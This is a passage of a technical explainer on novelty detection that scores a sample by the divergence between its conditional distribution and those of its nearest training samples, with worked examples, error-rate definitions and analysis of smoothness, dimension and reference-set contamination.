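# Novelty detection by comparing a sample's conditional distribution with those of its nearest training samples

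## What is compared when a sample is scored against its nearest training samples?

Novelty detection is the task of recognising inputs that do not resemble a machine-learning model's training data. It is also called anomaly detection, one-class classification or out-of-distribution detection. For example, a scan with a lesion is novel to a model of brain tissue trained on scans of healthy volunteers, and a Catalan sentence is novel to a translation system trained on Spanish. The model will still produce an output for such an input, often with no sign that anything is wrong. Samples from the same source as the training data are in-distribution (ID), and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD), or novel. In *q-Space Novelty Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, Vasilev, Golkov and colleagues (2018) assume, as is usual, that only normal samples are available during training, which rules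 out training a classifier on both normal and novel samples. They list medical diagnosis, fraud detection and failure detection in industrial systems among the applications.

Many models assign each input a probability distribution, such as a set of class probabilities. One family of novelty detectors stores the training samples' distributions and compares the test sample's distribution with those of the most similar training samples. If it lies far from them, the detector treats the test sample as novel. Researchers in medical imaging, text generation, image classification, clinical alerting and statistics seem to have arrived at versions of this idea separately, and it has no settled name.

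### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector reduces each input to one number, the novelty score, which should be higher the less the input resembles the training data. It flags the input if the score is above a threshold and accepts it otherwise. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a statistical test on a single sample. The null hypothesis is that the sample comes from the training distribution, the alternative is that it comes from some other one, and the score is the test statistic. The paper also proves that practically any such score fails to detect some new distributions. If different inputs share the same score, shifting probability among them can produce a new distribution whose scores are spread exactly like those of the training data. Against that distribution, the test catches novel samples no more often than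 it raises false alarms. Which distributions the test misses this way depends on the choice of score.

OOD samples are usually unavailable when the threshold is set. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) uses ID validation samples instead. In *RAINPROOF*, a detector for text generators, Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022) choose the threshold so that at least 80% of the ID data pass, reasoning that even careful datasets may contain many outliers. For neighbour-based scores, the normal samples used for calibration have to come from outside the stored set, because a stored sample is its own nearest neighbour and gets a score of exactly zero.

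To compare detectors without committing to a threshold, most studies report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of novel samples caught against the share of normal samples wrongly flagged, for every possible threshold. Its area equals the probability that a random OOD sample scores higher than a random ID sample, which is how *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) interprets it: 0.5 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. Suppose two novel samples score 0.9 and 0.4, and two normal ones 0.5 and 0.1. Of the four possible pairs, three have the novel sample on top, so the AUROC is 0.75. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) adds the rule for ties, which count as half. (The appendix of *RAINPROOF* prints the inequality the wrong way round, with the normal sample on top; its tables treat a higher AUROC as better.)

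The false positive rate (FPR) is easier to misread because papers define it in two opposite ways. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treats normal samples as the positive class, so its FPR is the share of novel samples accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of normal ones. Darrin and colleagues treat novel samples as the positive class, so their FPR is the share of normal samples flagged when the detector catches 95% of novel ones. Suppose a detector is tested on 1,000 normal and 100 novel samples. If a threshold that accepts 950 normal samples also accepts 30 novel ones, the FPR is 30% by the first definition. If catching 95 novel samples means flagging 200 normal ones, the same detector has an FPR of 20% by the second definition. Lower is better under both definitions, but the two figures are not comparable.

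Neither AUROC nor FPR depends on how rare novelty is. Vasilev and colleagues tested their detectors on brain scans containing more than 5 million voxels (small cubes of tissue), of which about 55,000 are lesions. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of the healthy voxels would produce roughly 250,000 false alarms, more than four for every lesion voxel.

### A distribution for every input

A conditional distribution, written p(·|x), gives the probability of each value of a variable for an input x. The dot stands for all the values together.

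The simplest case is a classifier, whose conditional distribution is over labels. For a photograph, a network with the classes cat, dog and fox might output the probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

A text generator produces many distributions for each input. A translation model writes its output one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a distribution over its entire vocabulary, given the source sentence and the tokens already written. Darrin and colleagues average these into a single distribution per sentence:

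$$\bar p(x)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S(x)|}\sum_{p\in\mathcal S(x)}p$$

$\mathcal S(x)$ is the collection of next-token distributions the model produces while translating x. Averaging them discards the order of the words, but it makes sentences of different lengths comparable and lets the detector store only one distribution for each reference sentence.

The third example is the encoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE). The encoder is a network that compresses an input into a short code z, and a second network, the decoder, reconstructs the input from the code. For an input x, the encoder outputs a distribution over codes, q(z|x), usually as the mean and spread of a Gaussian. In the brain-scan experiments of Vasilev and colleagues, each voxel has 46 measurements and the code has 8, 16 or 24 dimensions. Since z is continuous, the sums in the formulas below become integrals.

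These distributions all come from a trained model, so they reflect its errors as well as the data. When a classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, it may be right far less than 90% of the time.

### The recipe and its two versions

The model first processes a reference set of ID samples $x_1,\dots,x_n$ offline, typically the training set or a part of it, and the detector stores each conditional distribution $p(\cdot|x_i)$. When a test sample $x$ arrives, the model computes $p(\cdot|x)$ and the detector looks up the nearest reference sample. The score is the divergence $D$ between the two samples' distributions, which measures how different they are. This procedure does not specify how to define "nearest".

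In one version the neighbour is chosen by distribution. The detector compares the test distribution with all stored ones and keeps the smallest divergence:

$$S_{\text{dist}}(x)=\min_{i} D\big(p(\cdot|x_i),\,p(\cdot|x)\big)$$

Vasilev and colleagues use this form for the encoder's distributions, and Darrin and colleagues use it for the averaged next-token distributions.

In the other version the neighbour is chosen by input. An ordinary distance d, between the inputs themselves or between the features that a network computes from them, picks the reference sample, and the distributions come in only afterwards:

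$$S_{\text{input}}(x)=D\big(p(\cdot|x_{i^*}),\,p(\cdot|x)\big),\qquad i^*=\arg\min_i d(x_i,x)$$

*A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (2020) describes a closely related method. It finds the k training samples nearest to a test input in the representation at some layer of the network and counts how many belong to each class. A likelihood-ratio test then measures how far these counts depart from those typical of normal inputs with the same predicted class. Detectors that rely on plain feature distance skip this comparison and report the distance $d(x_{i^*},x)$ itself.

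With the same divergence and reference set, $S_{\text{dist}}$ cannot exceed $S_{\text{input}}$, because a minimum over all reference samples is at most the value for any one of them. This does not make the detector more lenient, since each score needs its own threshold. More importantly, $S_{\text{dist}}$ depends on the input only through p(·|x). If a classifier assigns 0.99 to "cat" for a photograph of a shoe, and it assigned 0.99 to some real cat in the reference set, $S_{\text{dist}}$ for the shoe is close to zero. $S_{\text{input}}$ can detect this case if the training images most like the shoe have different class probabilities. But it is informative only where similar inputs ordinarily have similar distributions, which depends on the model and the data.

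### Five measures of difference

Take two distributions P and Q with probabilities $P_j$ and $Q_j$, and natural logarithms throughout. Five measures cover most of what follows.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, under P, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)=\sum_j P_j\ln\frac{P_j}{Q_j}$$

The Rényi divergence is a family with an adjustable order α, which approaches KL as α approaches 1 and gives more weight to improbable values as α gets smaller:

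$$D_\alpha(P\|Q)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\sum_j P_j^{\alpha}Q_j^{1-\alpha}$$

The Bhattacharyya distance is the negative logarithm of the overlap between the distributions, an overlap that runs from 0 for distributions with nothing in common to 1 for identical ones:

$$D_B(P,Q)=-\ln\sum_j\sqrt{P_jQ_j}$$

The Fisher–Rao distance is the length of the shortest path between P and Q along the surface of a sphere, once each distribution has become a point with coordinates $2\sqrt{P_j}$, a construction that *On Closed-Form Expressions for the Fisher-Rao Distance* (2023) sets out:

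$$d_{FR}(P,Q)=2\arccos\sum_j\sqrt{P_jQ_j}$$

The Wasserstein-1 distance is the least total cost of turning P into Q by moving probability, where $\pi_{jl}\ge 0$ is the amount moved from value j to value l and c(j,l) is the distance between those values:

$$W_1(P,Q)=\min_{\pi}\sum_{j,l}\pi_{jl}\,c(j,l),\qquad \sum_l\pi_{jl}=P_j,\quad \sum_j\pi_{jl}=Q_j$$

The Bhattacharyya distance, the Fisher–Rao distance and the Rényi divergence of order 1/2 are all computed from the same sum, the Bhattacharyya coefficient. *GSVD for Geometry-Grounded Dataset Comparison* (2026) notes that Fisher–Rao is a monotone function of the coefficient, and *On the Renyi Divergence, Joint Range of Relative Entropies* (2015) gives the Rényi divergence of order 1/2 as −2 times the coefficient's logarithm, or twice the Bhattacharyya distance. The three measures therefore always choose the same neighbour by distribution,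 and with a single neighbour they rank all test samples identically and have the same AUROC. Constant factors do not affect the ranking either. For instance, Darrin and colleagues multiply the arccosine by 2/π instead of 2, so that their Fisher–Rao distance runs from 0 to 1.

The order of the arguments matters because KL divergence is not symmetric. According to *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012), Rényi divergence is symmetric only at order 1/2, and KL is the order-1 case. *RAINPROOF* puts the reference distribution first. KL matching, a related method described in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019), puts the test distribution first and compares it with one typical distribution per class instead of with every stored sample.

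KL(P‖Q) is infinite if P gives some value a positive probability and Q gives it none, however alike the distributions are elsewhere. *Finding Likely Errors with Bayesian Specifications* (2017) compared a learned detector of unusual computer programs with a simpler method that scored each program by its smallest KL divergence to any program in a corpus. This score was infinite for the top 25% of programs, so they all tied. The Rényi divergence of an order below 1 is safer, since it becomes infinite only when the two distributions do not overlap at all. Exact zeros are common in distributions made from raw counts, but they arise only through rounding in classifiers and text generators that use the softmax function, which turns raw scores into strictly positive probabilities.

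### A worked example with three classes

Let the test photograph have the class probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for cat, dog and fox. The reference set holds three samples: A with (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), B with (0.45, 0.35, 0.20) and C with (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). For A, the KL divergence with the reference first is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.3}+0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.2}\approx 0.529-0.090-0.069=0.370$$

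The same sum gives about 0.007 for B and 0.554 for C. If the neighbour is chosen by distribution, it is B and the score is 0.007. Suppose A is the closest input, perhaps because both photographs show an animal on the same sofa. Choosing the neighbour by input then gives a score of 0.370. A detector with a threshold of 0.1 would accept the photograph in the first case and flag it in the second. The high score may mean that something is wrong with the photograph, or only that the boundary between two classes runs between it and A.

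| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, reference first | 0.370 | 0.007 | 0.554 |
| KL, test sample first | 0.521 | 0.006 | 0.649 |
| Rényi, order 1/2 | 0.226 | 0.003 | 0.313 |
| Bhattacharyya | 0.113 | 0.002 | 0.157 |
| Fisher–Rao | 0.932 | 0.114 | 1.091 |
| Wasserstein-1, all classes equally far apart | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Wasserstein-1, classes at positions 1, 2 and 3 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

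B is the nearest by every measure. A is farther away than C only in the last row. That row's measure would be the appropriate one if the classes were mild, moderate and severe instead of three animals, because moving probability from severe to mild would then count as twice the distance of moving it to moderate. The other measures do not depend on the order of the classes.

KL matching gives yet another answer because it compares the test sample with an average of training samples. Its template for "cat" would be (0.675, 0.2, 0.125), the average of A and B, the two samples for which cat is the most probable class. The test sample's divergence from this template is 0.066, about ten times its divergence from B alone. Templates save much storage, but averaging largely hides an unusual training sample.

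Most detectors use more than one neighbour. The natural extension averages the divergences over a set $N_k(x)$ of k neighbours:

$$S^{(k)}(x)=\frac1k\sum_{i\in N_k(x)}D\big(p(\cdot|x_i),\,p(\cdot|x)\big)$$

When the neighbours are chosen by distribution, the score can only rise or stay level as k grows, since each further neighbour is at least as far away as the last. Here it rises from 0.007 for k = 1 to 0.188 for k = 2 and 0.310 for k = 3. With k above 1, a single odd or mislabelled training sample is no longer enough to let a novel input pass. But normal cases of a rare kind get inflated scores if the reference set holds fewer than k samples like them, and B is such a case. When the neighbours are chosen by input, the average can move either way. If B is the second-closest input, the score falls from 0.370 to 0.188, and if C is, it rises to 0.462. In this version, averaging mainly makes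 the score depend less on which training sample happens to lie closest.

One could also average the neighbours' distributions first and then compute a single divergence. Van Erven and Harremoës show that KL is jointly convex, which implies that this pooled score is never higher than the average of the separate ones. It can be much lower, because averaging a confident cat distribution with a confident dog distribution gives one much like that of an animal that could be either. For example, A and C average to (0.5, 0.425, 0.075), at a divergence of only 0.074 from the test sample, while their separate divergences average 0.462.

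Detectors that measure plain distances also differ in how they compute the score. *High-Dimensional Latents Should Be Diagnosed Through Phase Structure* (2026) averages the distances to the three nearest samples in a VAE's code space. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) uses only the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour and negates it, so a high score means the sample is normal.

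### Ambiguous is not the same as novel

Much simpler scores need no stored samples. A common choice is the entropy of the test sample's own distribution, $H(p)=-\sum_j p_j\ln p_j$, which is highest when all values are equally probable. The test photograph's entropy is about 1.03 nats (the unit of entropy under natural logarithms), close to the maximum of ln 3 ≈ 1.10 for three classes, so an entropy score would probably flag it. But B, a training sample, has an entropy of 1.05. The photograph may be another picture of the ambiguous kind that the training data already contain, which comparing it with B reveals and its entropy alone cannot.

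Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, explain the confusion with the standard distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the data and remains however much data is added, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of training data and shrinks as more is added. To separate the two, they built Dirty-MNIST by adding digits with several plausible labels to a collection of handwritten digits, and used pictures of clothing as the OOD data. Entropy separated the clear digits from the ambiguous ones, but its values for the clothing were arbitrary and could not be distinguished from those for the digits. Models trained on the same data could give the same OOD sample low, middling or high entropy. The problem is hardly visible on common benchmarks with few ambiguous images. In their tests, entropy reached an AUROC of 0.94 at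 distinguishing street-view house numbers from the ten classes of small photographs on which the model had trained.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that uncertainty-based methods mistake high uncertainty for novelty, that feature-based methods mistake distance in feature space for novelty, and that neither larger models nor more data remove the resulting errors. Comparing a sample's distribution with those of reference samples partly addresses the first problem, since an ambiguous input no longer counts as novel merely for being ambiguous. It does not help with a novel input whose distribution happens to match a stored one. For example, if the classifier outputs (0.45, 0.35, 0.20) for a shoe, the distribution matches B's exactly and $S_{\text{dist}}$ is zero.

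## When do near neighbours have similar conditional distributions?

Choosing the neighbour by input makes sense only if inputs that lie close together usually have similar conditional distributions. Total variation distance is a convenient way to state this assumption. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_j|P_j-Q_j|$$

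It runs from 0 to 1 and coincides with the Wasserstein-1 distance when all values are equally far apart. The conditional distribution is smooth if there is a constant L such that, for every pair of inputs,

$$\mathrm{TV}\big(p(\cdot|x),\,p(\cdot|x')\big)\le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

### What smoothness guarantees

If the nearest reference sample of a normal input lies at distance r, then $S_{\text{input}}$, measured in total variation, is at most Lr. $S_{\text{dist}}$ is never larger than $S_{\text{input}}$, so the same bound applies to it. With L = 2 and r = 0.03, neither score can exceed 0.06. If nearly all normal samples have a neighbour within distance r, a threshold of Lr produces hardly any false alarms.

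The guarantee also extends to some of the other measures. The Bhattacharyya coefficient is at least 1 − TV, so the Bhattacharyya distance is at most −ln(1 − Lr) when Lr is below 1. KL divergence has no such bound. The distributions (0.95, 0.05) and (0.999999999, 0.000000001) differ by only 0.05 in total variation, but the KL divergence of the first from the second is about 0.84. A detector based on KL can therefore raise a false alarm even when the neighbour is close and has almost the same distribution.

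The bound also limits what $S_{\text{input}}$ can catch. The score can exceed a threshold t only if a neighbour is farther away than t/L, so a detector that measures only distance, with threshold t/L, would flag every sample that $S_{\text{input}}$ flags. Where smoothness holds, comparing distributions can improve on that detector only by reducing false alarms. For example, an unusually dark photograph of a cat may be far from every stored photograph and still get the usual class probabilities.

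*Minimax Optimal Conditional Density Estimation under Total Variation Smoothness* (Li, Neykov and Balakrishnan, 2021) shows that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable when the distributions must be estimated from observed outcomes. The proof divides the range of inputs into tiny intervals and, for each one, randomly picks one of two outcome distributions that average to the uniform distribution. If the intervals are small enough, hardly any two samples share one. The data then look as if outcomes were uniform everywhere, and no estimator can determine which distribution applies where. For every sample size, a construction like this keeps the worst-case error above a fixed constant. For its positive results, the paper assumes that the distribution changes by at most a multiple of ‖x − x'‖^γ between inputs x and x', with γ no greater than 1. A larger exponent would rule out any change,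 because the total change permitted between two inputs would shrink to zero as the path between them was divided into smaller steps.

A detector that stores a model's outputs avoids this estimation problem because the model gives it each distribution exactly. It still needs L to be moderate. If a classifier's output goes from (0.99, 0.01) to (0.01, 0.99) within a distance of 0.1, L must be at least 9.8, and a neighbour at that distance guarantees only that the score is at most 0.98. Such jumps are expected at the boundary between two classes, even if the output changes slowly elsewhere.

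### Do neighbours get close enough?

A lemma that Cover and Hart published in 1967 answers this question for unlimited data. If the test sample and the n reference samples are independent draws from the same distribution, the nearest reference sample converges to the test sample with probability one as n grows (restated by Li, Chen and colleagues in *Nearest-Neighbor Sampling Based Conditional Independence Testing*, 2023). This happens because any ball around a typical point has a positive probability, so a reference sample eventually lands in it. *Universal consistency of the k-NN rule in metric spaces and Nagata dimension* (2020) gives a version for k neighbours in any separable metric space, such as Euclidean space or the set of class-probability vectors.

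Li, Chen and colleagues test whether two variables X and Y are independent given a third variable Z, which requires artificial values of X that follow its distribution given Z. For each sample, they find the nearest neighbour by Z in a separate half of the data and copy its X. The copy is a draw from the neighbour's conditional distribution, which may differ from the sample's own, so the method needs the two distributions to be similar. They prove that the total variation distance between them tends to zero in probability as the number of samples grows, provided that the conditional distribution has bounded curvature in Z and the density of Z has bounded second derivatives. The theorem gives no rate, so it does not show how many samples are enough.

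They also tried the procedure on 1,000 simulated samples with a 50-dimensional Z, using half of them as references. The copied values matched the true histograms reasonably well, while two kinds of generative adversarial network (a neural network trained to imitate data) matched them poorly. But the procedure didn't need close neighbours to do well in these simulations. In one of them, X does not depend on Z, so any sample would do as the neighbour. In the other, the mean of X varies with Z, but its standard deviation is only roughly 0.16, compared with 0.7 for the noise, so even a distant neighbour has nearly the right distribution.

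Inputs that are close together do not always have similar conditional distributions. Györfi, Pestov and colleagues (2026), in *On k-nearest-neighbor regression in metric spaces*, recall a construction with normally distributed inputs in an infinite-dimensional space. It contains a set M of positive probability, but the share of a ball's probability that lies in M tends to zero as the ball shrinks, even when the ball is centred on a point of M. If the label is whether an input belongs to M, a member's close neighbours are nearly all non-members. In finite-dimensional Euclidean space this can happen only at a negligible set of points. For vectors of pixels or features, the neighbours' labels therefore give the right probabilities in the limit as the sample grows, even without smoothness. This is consistent with the impossibility result of Li, Neykov and Balakrishnan, because a large enough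 sample exists for each distribution, but how large it must be depends on the distribution, and no single size is enough for all of them.

Györfi and colleagues also bound the error for a finite sample. Suppose a detector estimates a class probability as the share of that class among the k nearest neighbours. Let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of the outcomes, and let h(u) be the most that the true probability can change between x and another point when the ball around x that just reaches the point contains a share u of all inputs. Under mild conditions on h,

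$$\text{mean squared error}\;\le\;\frac{\sigma^2}{k}+h\!\left(\frac kn\right)^2$$

Using more neighbours reduces the noise in the first term but increases the second term, because the added neighbours lie farther away. With k fixed, the noise remains however large the sample. For example, if the outcomes are fair coin tosses scored as +1 and −1, the error is exactly 1/k. The first term is zero when each reference is stored with its exact distribution instead of a single outcome. One neighbour can therefore be enough for a detector that stores a model's outputs, at least in the limit, but a detector that stores outcomes needs many.

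### A test for whole samples

Chattejee, Niu and Bhattacharya (2024), in *A Kernel-Based Conditional Two-Sample Test Using Nearest Neighbors*, use neighbours to answer a related question with firm error rates: do two sources of outcomes have the same conditional distribution given the same inputs? The data are inputs $x_u$, each with one outcome $a_u$ from the first source and one outcome $b_u$ from the second. A kernel κ measures how similar two outcomes are. For two samples u and v, the test computes

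$$H(u,v)=\kappa(a_u,a_v)+\kappa(b_u,b_v)-\kappa(a_u,b_v)-\kappa(a_v,b_u)$$

which is positive when outcomes resemble those from their own source more than those from the other. Ideally u and v would have the same input, but continuous inputs practically never repeat, so v runs over the K nearest neighbours of u. The statistic is the average of H over all such pairs. As n grows, it converges to a quantity that is zero only if the two conditional distributions agree for almost every input.

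If the two conditional distributions agree, H has an expected value of exactly zero for any u and v, however far apart. The false-alarm rate therefore does not depend on how close the neighbours are, but the power to detect a difference does. The statistic divided by its estimated standard deviation approaches a standard normal variable, so the false-alarm rate tends to the chosen level, and the power against any fixed difference tends to 1. The proof requires K to grow more slowly than $n^{1/44}$, which is only about 1.4 at a million samples, so K is constant in practice. These guarantees are asymptotic. To control false alarms at every sample size, the researcher must be able to draw new outcomes from one of the two conditional distributions and compare the observed statistic with values computed from those draws. At a 5% level, 20 redraws are enough for the power to tend to 1.

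The test detected that an image classifier's class probabilities were poorly calibrated. It does not show whether a particular image is novel, because its statistic averages over all inputs. One strange image among 10,000 ordinary ones hardly changes the statistic, and a rejection does not identify which inputs are responsible. Conformal methods, by contrast, control the false-alarm rate for a single new case.

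### The effect of dimension

How quickly neighbours approach depends on the number of dimensions. Bhattacharyya, Chakrabarti and Chakraborti (2018), in *The average distance of the n-th neighbour in a uniform distribution*, derive the mean distance to the nearest of n points spread evenly over a unit volume in d dimensions, leaving aside the effects of edges:

$$\langle r_1\rangle=\frac{\Gamma(d/2+1)^{1/d}\;\Gamma(1+1/d)}{\sqrt\pi}\;n^{-1/d}$$

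Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For up to 20 dimensions the fraction in front is between about 0.5 and 1.2, so $n^{-1/d}$ decides the matter. With a million points:

| Dimensions | Factor $n^{-1/d}$ | Mean distance to the nearest point | Increase in n that halves the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 4 times |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.042 | 32 times |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 1,024 times |
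| 20 | 0.50 | 0.59 | about a million times |

When L = 1, smoothness limits the score of a typical normal sample to the mean distance. This limit is tiny in 2 dimensions, but in 20 dimensions it is 0.59 out of a maximum of 1, and a threshold that high would miss most novel samples.

Detectors that estimate the distributions from outcomes do no better. Li, Neykov and Balakrishnan derive, up to a constant factor, the fastest rate at which any estimator's error can shrink as the sample size $n$ grows. For a one-dimensional outcome and the simplest degree of smoothness, that rate is $n^{-1/(d+3)}$, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. Halving the error therefore takes 32 times as much data in 2 dimensions and more than 8 million times as much in 20.

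In high dimensions, the nearest neighbour is also hardly nearer than the other points. *Lower Bounds on Performance of Metric Tree Indexing Schemes* (2008) gives an example of 10,000 random points in a 50-dimensional cube, where the median distance to the nearest neighbour was 1.97 and the mean distance between two points was 2.87. For data in a cube with a density that is not too concentrated, Giannella (2009) proves in *New Instability Results for High Dimensional Nearest Neighbor Search* that the ratio of the distances from a query point to any two data points tends to 1, unless the number of data points grows exponentially with the dimension. Using more neighbours therefore adds little distance in high dimensions. According to the formula of Bhattacharyya and colleagues, the tenth neighbour is on average about 3.5 times as far away as the first in 2 dimensions, but only 15% farther in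 20.

A search can still find the right neighbour when all distances are nearly equal. In the simulations of *The Curse Revisited* (2021), the relative difference between the closest and farthest points vanished as noisy dimensions were added, yet in some settings the point nearest to the noisy point was still very probably its true neighbour. This helps a classifier that only needs the right neighbour, but a novelty score also needs that neighbour to be near, because the limit on the score is L times the distance.

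In *Statistical Analysis of Nearest Neighbor Methods for Anomaly Detection*, Gu, Akoglu and Rinaldo (2019) tested the average distance to the k nearest neighbours as an anomaly score on real datasets. It reached AUROCs of about 0.98 on two datasets with 30 and 33 dimensions, but only 0.56 to 0.72 on four datasets with 500 to 4,970 dimensions. Dimension may not explain the whole gap, because the datasets also differ in other ways. The local outlier factor, which compares a sample's neighbour distances with those of its neighbours, did clearly better on three of the four higher-dimensional datasets (for example, 0.78 against 0.72) but worse on both lower-dimensional ones.

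How quickly neighbours approach each other as the training set grows depends on the dimension of the region the data occupy. If images of a million pixels vary in only five ways, their neighbours approach at the rate for five dimensions. If the neighbour is chosen by distribution instead, the rate depends on the dimension of the distributions. With three classes, the probabilities have two free dimensions, whatever the number of pixels, and the distance to the closest stored distribution shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/2}$. This version also does not need the conditional distribution to vary smoothly with the input. It only needs stored distributions to come close to the test sample's own, which the Cover–Hart lemma guarantees for normal samples. The same guarantee holds for many novel samples, so this version can fail to detect them.

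### A novel input with a familiar prediction

$S_{\text{dist}}$ misses a shoe that receives the same class probabilities as a stored cat. $S_{\text{input}}$ also misses it if that cat is the nearest stored photograph. This is less common, because $S_{\text{dist}}$ misses the shoe if its probabilities match those of any photograph in the reference set. A ten-class classifier that is nearly always certain effectively has only ten different outputs, so $S_{\text{dist}}$ misses a novel input that receives any one of them. Smoothness doesn't prevent these misses, because it puts an upper limit on scores but no lower limit.

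The theory of neighbour distances does not help here either. Gu and colleagues prove that these distances separate novel samples from most normal ones, but they assume a gap between the regions that the two kinds occupy. A detector that keeps only the class probabilities maps the shoe and the cat to the same point, so the gap is zero and the theorem does not apply.

The usual remedy is a richer distribution, such as one over a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens or over a hidden code, because two unrelated inputs are less likely to match across the whole distribution. But a richer distribution usually has more dimensions, so a normal sample lies farther from its closest match and gets a higher score. The model may also still map novel inputs to familiar distributions. For example, detectors built on variational autoencoders can fail on the handwritten digit 1. Adding the distance between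 the inputs to the score would detect the shoe, but it would also bring back the false alarms on dark photographs.

### More reference samples, lower scores

When the neighbour is chosen by distribution, the score is a minimum over the reference set, so adding reference samples can only lower it or leave it unchanged, whether the test sample is novel or normal. In the example with three animals, the test photograph has a KL score of 0.370 when the reference set is A and C. Adding B lowers the score to 0.007, so a detector with a threshold of 0.1 now accepts the photograph, whether or not it is novel. As the reference set grows, the score tends to zero for every input whose distribution normal samples can also produce. If the training data contain ambiguous cases of all kinds, normal samples may produce almost every possible distribution. Choosing the neighbour by input is safer in this respect,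 because an additional sample can raise the score as well as lower it, and an input far from all normal inputs remains far from the nearest one however many samples are added.

*Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) describes a similar effect in classification. Two classes follow normal distributions with the same spread σ and different means. As the sample grows, the most extreme member of one class eventually passes the mean of the other, so a theory that relies on a minimum separation between the classes no longer applies. If the means are 2σ apart, the paper's lower bound guarantees this, on average, from about 24,000 samples, though far fewer are actually needed. A few stray samples need not hurt average accuracy, but they can affect a detector that keeps only the smallest divergence.

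Resetting the threshold whenever the reference set changes partly solves this, because normal scores fall too. If the n stored distributions have density f around the test sample's distribution, in d dimensions, the distance to the closest one is roughly proportional to $(nf)^{-1/d}$. The ratio between two test samples' scores then depends on the densities and hardly on n. A novel sample whose distribution is rare among normal samples therefore keeps a relatively high score, and the AUROC need not fall. But as the reference set grows, more and more novel samples will score below a threshold chosen for a smaller set.

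Another repair is to let k grow in proportion to n. Gu and colleagues show that the distance to the k-th neighbour then converges to a positive value, the radius of the smallest ball around the test sample that contains a fraction k/n of the probability mass. They use Euclidean distance, but the result can be applied to class probabilities by using the coordinates $2\sqrt{P_j}$, where Euclidean distance ranks neighbours in the same order as Fisher–Rao distance. In their comparison on synthetic benchmarks, they set k to 3% of n, which inflates the scores of any kind of normal sample that makes up less than 3% of the data. Neither repair helps detect a novel sample whose conditional distribution is common among normal samples.

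### Novel or mislabelled samples in the reference set

If a detector compares each sample with only its nearest neighbour, one novel sample in the reference set is enough to hide every later one that resembles it. This is hard to avoid in large reference sets. If one sample in a thousand is novel, a random set of 100 has about a 10% chance of containing at least one, and a set of 1,000 has a 63% chance. In detectors that store labels or outcomes, a mislabelled sample does similar damage by making the wrong outcome look normal in its neighbourhood. If the stored distributions come from a model, the wrong label matters only as far as the model has learned it.

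In *ARES*, Goodge et al. (2022) measured how anomalies in the training set affect a detector that compares how well an autoencoder reconstructs a sample with how well it reconstructs the sample's neighbours. On handwritten digits, performance generally fell as the share of anomalies grew, but larger neighbourhoods were more robust. When several digits counted as normal, the largest neighbourhood (k = 500) performed best at every level of contamination except 0% and 10%.

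Gu and colleagues explain how large k has to be. Let ε be the share of novel samples in the reference set and η the gap between the normal and the novel region. In the worst case all the novel samples sit at one point, and if k/n is no greater than ε, a new sample at that point has all k neighbours at distance zero. If k/n is larger, the average distance from a novel sample to its neighbours is at least

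$$\Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{k/n}\Big)\,\eta$$

apart from sampling error. With 10,000 references and 2% contamination, 200 neighbours guarantee nothing, 300 guarantee a third of the gap and 1,000 guarantee 80% of it. Few detectors average over that many. Normal samples near the edge of the data also get higher scores as k grows, and Gu and colleagues can rule out confusion only for samples well inside the normal region.

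Cleaning the reference set is an alternative that keeps k small. In *Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection* (2020), a detector that uses plain feature distance lost some accuracy when the training images included anomalies. Removing the half of the training images with the most distant neighbours improved accuracy significantly. This works on scattered anomalies but not on a tight cluster of near-identical ones, because its members are one another's close neighbours. Such clusters do the most harm when k is small. The procedure also removes rare normal images, so similar images will later look novel. It doesn't catch wrong labels, since a mislabelled cat still looks like a cat. One could instead remove references whose distributions differ from those of their neighbours, but such differences are normal near the boundary between two classes, so the detector would lose samples it needs there.

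## How does the comparison work in variational autoencoders and other generative models?

Unlike a classifier, a variational autoencoder (VAE) can be trained on normal inputs alone, without labels. Its encoder gives every input x a conditional distribution, the Gaussian q(z|x) over hidden codes, and a detector can compare these Gaussians just as it compares class probabilities. Training determines how the VAE arranges its codes, and therefore whether nearby Gaussians belong to similar inputs.

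### How training arranges the codes

For each training input, the training procedure draws a code z from q(z|x), and the decoder turns z into a distribution p(x|z) over inputs. Training minimises the sum of this loss over all training inputs:

$$\mathcal L(x)=-\mathbb E_{z\sim q(z|x)}\big[\ln p(x|z)\big]+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, which is high when the decoder gives the original input a low probability. The second term penalises Gaussians that differ from the standard normal distribution N(0,I), which has mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension. Without the penalty, the encoder could give each input a tiny region of its own, and the distances between codes would be a poor measure of how similar the inputs are. The penalty pushes the Gaussians together until they overlap. A code drawn from where two Gaussians overlap could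 have come from either input, so the decoder can reconstruct both well only if they are similar.

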